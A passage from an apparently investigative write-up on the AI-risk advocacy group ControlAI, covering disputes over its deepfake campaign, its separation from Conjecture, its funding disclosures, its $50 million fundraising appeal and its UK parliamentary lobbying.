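Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He pointed out that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent whatever they think about extinction, and that someone can make it from a single photograph. He asked Habryka which claims overstated the harm, and invited him to make the cost-benefit case.

Habryka's argument about the statistics was stronger than his argument about motives. ControlAI's headline figures were that sexual deepfakes had increased by over 400% in a year and deepfake fraud by 3000%. A 3000% rise can mean very little if the starting number was tiny, so these figures convey alarm better than they convey the size of the problem. But poor statistics are common in campaigning, and they don't show that the campaigners were insincere. ControlAI has since called the campaign a sincere effort.

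The TIME interview is better evidence about motives than anything either man offered. In it, Leahy openly treated deepfakes as a step towards controlling AGI, which supports part of Habryka's guess. But he said so to a major magazine, which put it in the headline, and that counts against the idea that he was hiding it. The people who joined the campaign may have had a different impression. ControlAI's own summary doesn't mention extinction, and presents it as a strength that most of the coalition came from "outside the AI risk sphere". An actor or MP who relied on that summary would not have learned that some of the organisers saw deepfakes as practice for something larger. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, though a person can want a deepfake law for its own sake and also hope it leads to broader controls on AI.

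In a separate discussion in 2026, Miotti quoted a critic's broader accusation that ControlAI's leadership had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had engaged in "strategic conflation of AI existential risk". The critic was probably Habryka, whom Miotti accused in the same discussion of having made vague accusations for years. The quotation does not include what the leaders had supposedly conflated existential risk with. Deepfakes are a plausible candidate, given Habryka's other comments, but this is not established. Habryka had also criticised Leahy in late 2024, over a technical plan from Conjecture.

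Miotti answered with a list of eleven public statements on extinction risk, and asked for specific examples with sources. The list begins with Leahy addressing members of the House of Lords in September 2023 and debating at the Cambridge Union that October. It continues with *The Compendium*, a long guide to extinction risk, and Miotti's policy plan *A Narrow Path*, both from October 2024, followed by articles, broadcasts and testimony to the Canadian parliament in 2025 and 2026. Miotti also argued that conflation would be difficult for a group that mentions extinction on its homepage and in campaigns supported by more than 130 lawmakers.

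The list is good evidence that ControlAI's leaders did not conceal their beliefs. It is weaker evidence for the period in dispute, because it has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, a gap that covers all of the EU and deepfake campaigns. Miotti could have filled that gap with Leahy's TIME interview. But the fact that they spoke about extinction in some places doesn't show what the group told its allies in others.

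The best-documented example of misleading rhetoric is older and unrelated to deepfakes. In late 2023, another critic noticed that the banner on ControlAI's X account attributed to Amodei an estimate of a "one in four chance" that AI causes human extinction. That figure was the top of Amodei's range, and the range was for a catastrophe, not extinction. This was also conflation, but it exaggerated extinction risk, whereas the deepfake campaign left it out.

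By 2026 Alfour and his critics agreed more than their tone suggested. One critic said he was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes. Alfour replied that he was arguing in his essay against more campaigns like that one. He blamed the AI safety community there for constantly finding alternatives to telling people plainly about extinction, and he counted ControlAI's early campaigns among those alternatives.

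## How separate from Conjecture did ControlAI become, and who pays for it?

ControlAI now has its own companies, chief executive and staff, so it is separate from Conjecture in law and in daily management. But the people have stayed close. Leahy, who ran Conjecture in 2023, joined ControlAI's staff in 2026, and Alfour still writes with ControlAI's chief executive. Who pays for the work is mostly unknown, because the only large donor on public record appears to be ControlAI's own UK company.

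### The two companies

ControlAI operates as a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in the US. Neither form has shareholders, so Conjecture's investors can't own a stake in the campaign. But a company limited by guarantee has members, who promise to pay a small sum if it fails and usually choose its directors. The legal form would allow Conjecture or its founders to be members. A 501(c)(4) suits a pressure group because it can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, although donations to it aren't tax-deductible.

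ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the UK company's legal name as Secure Future Research Ltd, "doing business as ControlAI". Anyone looking for its directors or accounts at Companies House, the UK's public register of companies, therefore has to search for that name.

The date the campaign left Conjecture is unclear. In October 2023 Miotti was running it while working for Conjecture. By the end of 2025 Secure Future Research had given money to the American body, so the UK company must have existed by then. The firm evidence is consistent with any date in those two years. The separation probably came in the first half, since ControlAI began contacting UK lawmakers in late 2024 with a small team of its own, but Conjecture could still have been paying some of those people. Even the date of incorporation would not settle this, because a company can exist for months before anyone works for it.

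ControlAI probably set up the American body in early 2025. The body's entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, has accounts that run from February to December 2025, and an eleven-month financial year usually means that an organisation is new.

### The people

The two bodies are for practical purposes one organisation. Miotti runs both, and they share an email address. ControlAI has a single staff list for the two countries, with him as chief executive, and the German register lists him as the only person who lobbies for the American body.

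At least two of the nine people on an early version of the staff list, Miotti and the policy researcher Adam Shimi, came from Conjecture. Shimi had run Conjecture's incubator for independent alignment researchers in 2022. The list is undated, but it must be older than March 2026 because Leahy isn't on it.

Leahy and Alfour, two of Conjecture's three founders, stayed involved from outside. Leahy advised ControlAI while he was still running Conjecture. In October 2024, a year after the campaign began, he and Alfour joined ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, along with Shimi and Chris Scammell, in writing *The Compendium*, a guide setting out their beliefs about extinction risk. This makes it unlikely that the two groups' views had diverged, but it doesn't show that Conjecture controlled ControlAI, since people often write with former colleagues.

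In March 2026 Leahy published a retrospective announcing that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. He now works for Miotti, who had worked under him in 2023. Miotti says that Leahy has moved to Washington and leads the American work.

Alfour's position is less clear. He co-wrote ControlAI's main fundraising appeal, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), with Miotti and Amadori. The appeal, published in April 2026, uses "we" for ControlAI throughout. That suggests he has a larger role than occasional advice, though the appeal doesn't give him a job title.

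Conjecture's closure ended its commercial interest in a cap on computing power, since it no longer has a product to protect. But the closure also brought Leahy, its former chief executive, onto ControlAI's staff, so ControlAI's leadership is now closer to the original 2023 group than it was before. This could satisfy a donor who wanted a campaign free of commercial interests, but a donor who doubted Leahy's judgement would have more reason to hesitate than in 2025.

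### What is known about the money

Nobody has said publicly who paid for the 2023 campaigns, including the video truck, the YouGov poll and the staff time. Conjecture is an obvious candidate because Miotti was working there and the company had raised roughly $10 million the year before. But there is no evidence that Conjecture paid for the campaigns, and a private donor could have done so. Alfour later said that ControlAI began with short campaigns partly to get funding, which suggests that the group was soon looking for money elsewhere.

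The German lobby register has the only hard figures. Germany makes organisations that lobby its parliament or government disclose their finances, and ControlAI's American body registered in January 2026. It reported between 110,001 and 120,000 euros in donations for February to December 2025, as the register gives ranges instead of exact sums. Organisations must name any donor who gave more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the total. The only such donor was Secure Future Research, whose gift fell in the same range as the total, so any other donors gave less than 10,000 euros between them.

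The donor has the same name as ControlAI's UK company, apart from the missing "Ltd", so the gift was almost certainly a transfer from that company to its American counterpart, with no conditions on how the money was spent. This explains how the Washington office got started, but not who funded the UK company.

The figures also don't show how much the UK company received, but it must have been much more than the American body did. ControlAI had between nine and fifteen full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026. Even nine employees at just £40,000 a year each would have cost £360,000, more than three times everything the American body received. It is therefore a serious mistake to quote the German figure as ControlAI's budget.

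The entry also lists no lobbying spending or lobbying staff in Germany for 2025, which is consistent with the body registering only in January 2026. It was meeting German politicians by that spring.

Further filings might not reveal the donors either. Small UK companies can publish accounts that leave out their income, and a 501(c)(4) must publish its annual tax return but can withhold its donors' names. Using these rules is not improper. But in 2023 the campaign accused AI companies of trying to capture a government summit, and a group that makes such accusations invites questions about its own backers. ControlAI could answer them most simply by publishing a list of its large donors.

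### The $50 million appeal

In their appeal, Miotti and colleagues asked for far more than the sums in the German register. They estimated that ControlAI would need about $50 million a year to have a real chance, about 10%, of winning an international ban on superintelligence in the next few years. With $500 million a year, they put the chance at about 30%.

The executive branch of a government negotiates treaties, and Miotti and colleagues argue that its officials rarely take bold positions on their own. Officials respond to pressure from many directions at once, including lawmakers, the news, voters and their own families. Most of these people have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction plainly, so Miotti and colleagues think ignorance is the main obstacle and is fairly cheap to fix. American campaigns on issues such as abortion or marijuana can cost hundreds of millions of dollars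 because each side spends to defeat the other. They expect much less opposition to a campaign about extinction, since almost nobody wants to die.

Most of the $50 million plan is to hire people to talk to politicians. About 18 full-time advocates would brief members of Congress, enough to meet all of them within three to six months. Another six or so would work on state legislatures. ControlAI would more than triple its efforts in the UK and match its current British work in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. It would also buy advertising that people would see roughly two billion times, on the theory that the average person has to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. For another $5 million a year, it could put at least one advocate in many other countries, including most of the G20.

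The appeal also rejects the approach of the deepfake campaign. Miotti and colleagues now write only about extinction from superintelligence, and they argue that a vague dislike of AI is sometimes "actively harmful" because it leads to weak laws that don't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Readers on LessWrong objected to the 10% figure, which was originally in the title. They pointed out that a footnote described the probabilities as "produced mostly by gut feeling". They also said the post gave no reason why the chance with $500 million should be 30% instead of 3% or 0.3%. One commenter also asked whether ControlAI had any record of accurate forecasts, such as past annual reports with predictions that usually came true.

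One of the authors explained that two of the three had guessed separately and both arrived at close to 10% and 30%. He had first listed the main barriers to a ban and estimated the chance of getting past each one, assuming success with the earlier ones. But multiplying many such steps can lower an estimate simply because someone has thought of more steps, so he went with his instinct. The exercise had made him slightly more pessimistic. The authors then changed the title.

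That was a candid reply, and a gut feeling is a legitimate way to express confidence, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether to give $50 million. Two colleagues who built the same plan and share most of their assumptions will often guess the same number, so their agreement adds little. Taken at face value, the estimates also support a budget of $50 million a year much better than one of $500 million. The first $50 million buys ten percentage points, at $5 million each, and the next $450 million buys twenty more, at $22.5 million each.

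Another reader thought that more awareness could make things worse. Early warnings about AI had helped to inspire the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who responded by building it, and politicians who learn that AI could be decisive in war might do the same. One author replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had kept doing what they already did, while decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favour caution. This is plausible for a parliament but less convincing for defence ministries, which were among the first to fund nuclear weapons after scientists warned what they could do.

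### What the separate organisation has done

ControlAI's case for more money depends on what it has done since it turned to briefing lawmakers. Its method, which it named the Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025, is to write specific policies, explain them to everyone with a part in the democratic process, and ask each person to take a public position. In the UK, this has mostly meant private meetings with individual lawmakers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* dates the first briefings there to November 2024, while an assessment of the campaign co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, dates the start of the outreach to December.

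By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 UK parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. They held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

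The assessment is not independent. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on a draft, and some of the data came from ControlAI. The assessment discloses all of this. The number of signatures is still fairly reliable, because ControlAI publishes the names and any politician listed without having signed could object.

The statement the politicians signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. It notes that scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority, and it warns that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. It asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban on superintelligence. A lawmaker could sign it and still oppose the treaty that ControlAI exists to win, so the 125 signatures show broad concern about advanced AI but not necessarily support for a ban. ControlAI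 also keeps a stricter count of lawmakers who publicly mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after one of its briefings. In April 2026, that count was 21 in the UK.

To judge whether 125 signatures is impressive, lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed. It was certainly quicker than Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, won over 87 MPs in about a year from 2011. ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs after sixteen months, so among MPs alone the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. (It also had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already supported, so ControlAI's result is still a good one for a small group with an unfamiliar issue.)

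The figures from other countries are less certain. Miotti and colleagues say one employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and prompted several parliamentary hearings. In the US, they report that roughly one employee briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. lgonza gives the same totals but says they took about nine months, which would nearly halve the rate. Later in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first American bill to ban superintelligence, though it isn't clear how much ControlAI contributed.

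ControlAI has made much less progress with the people who would negotiate a treaty. By lgonza's count, UK ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group has briefed the prime minister's office, but it spends most of its effort on backbench MPs and peers. Its theory is that they can put pressure on the government, but they have barely begun to do so.

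By May 2026, none of this had gone further in Westminster than an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it in March. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, much like the "kill switch" that Miotti and Wasil had proposed before the Bletchley summit. The Commons had not yet considered it.
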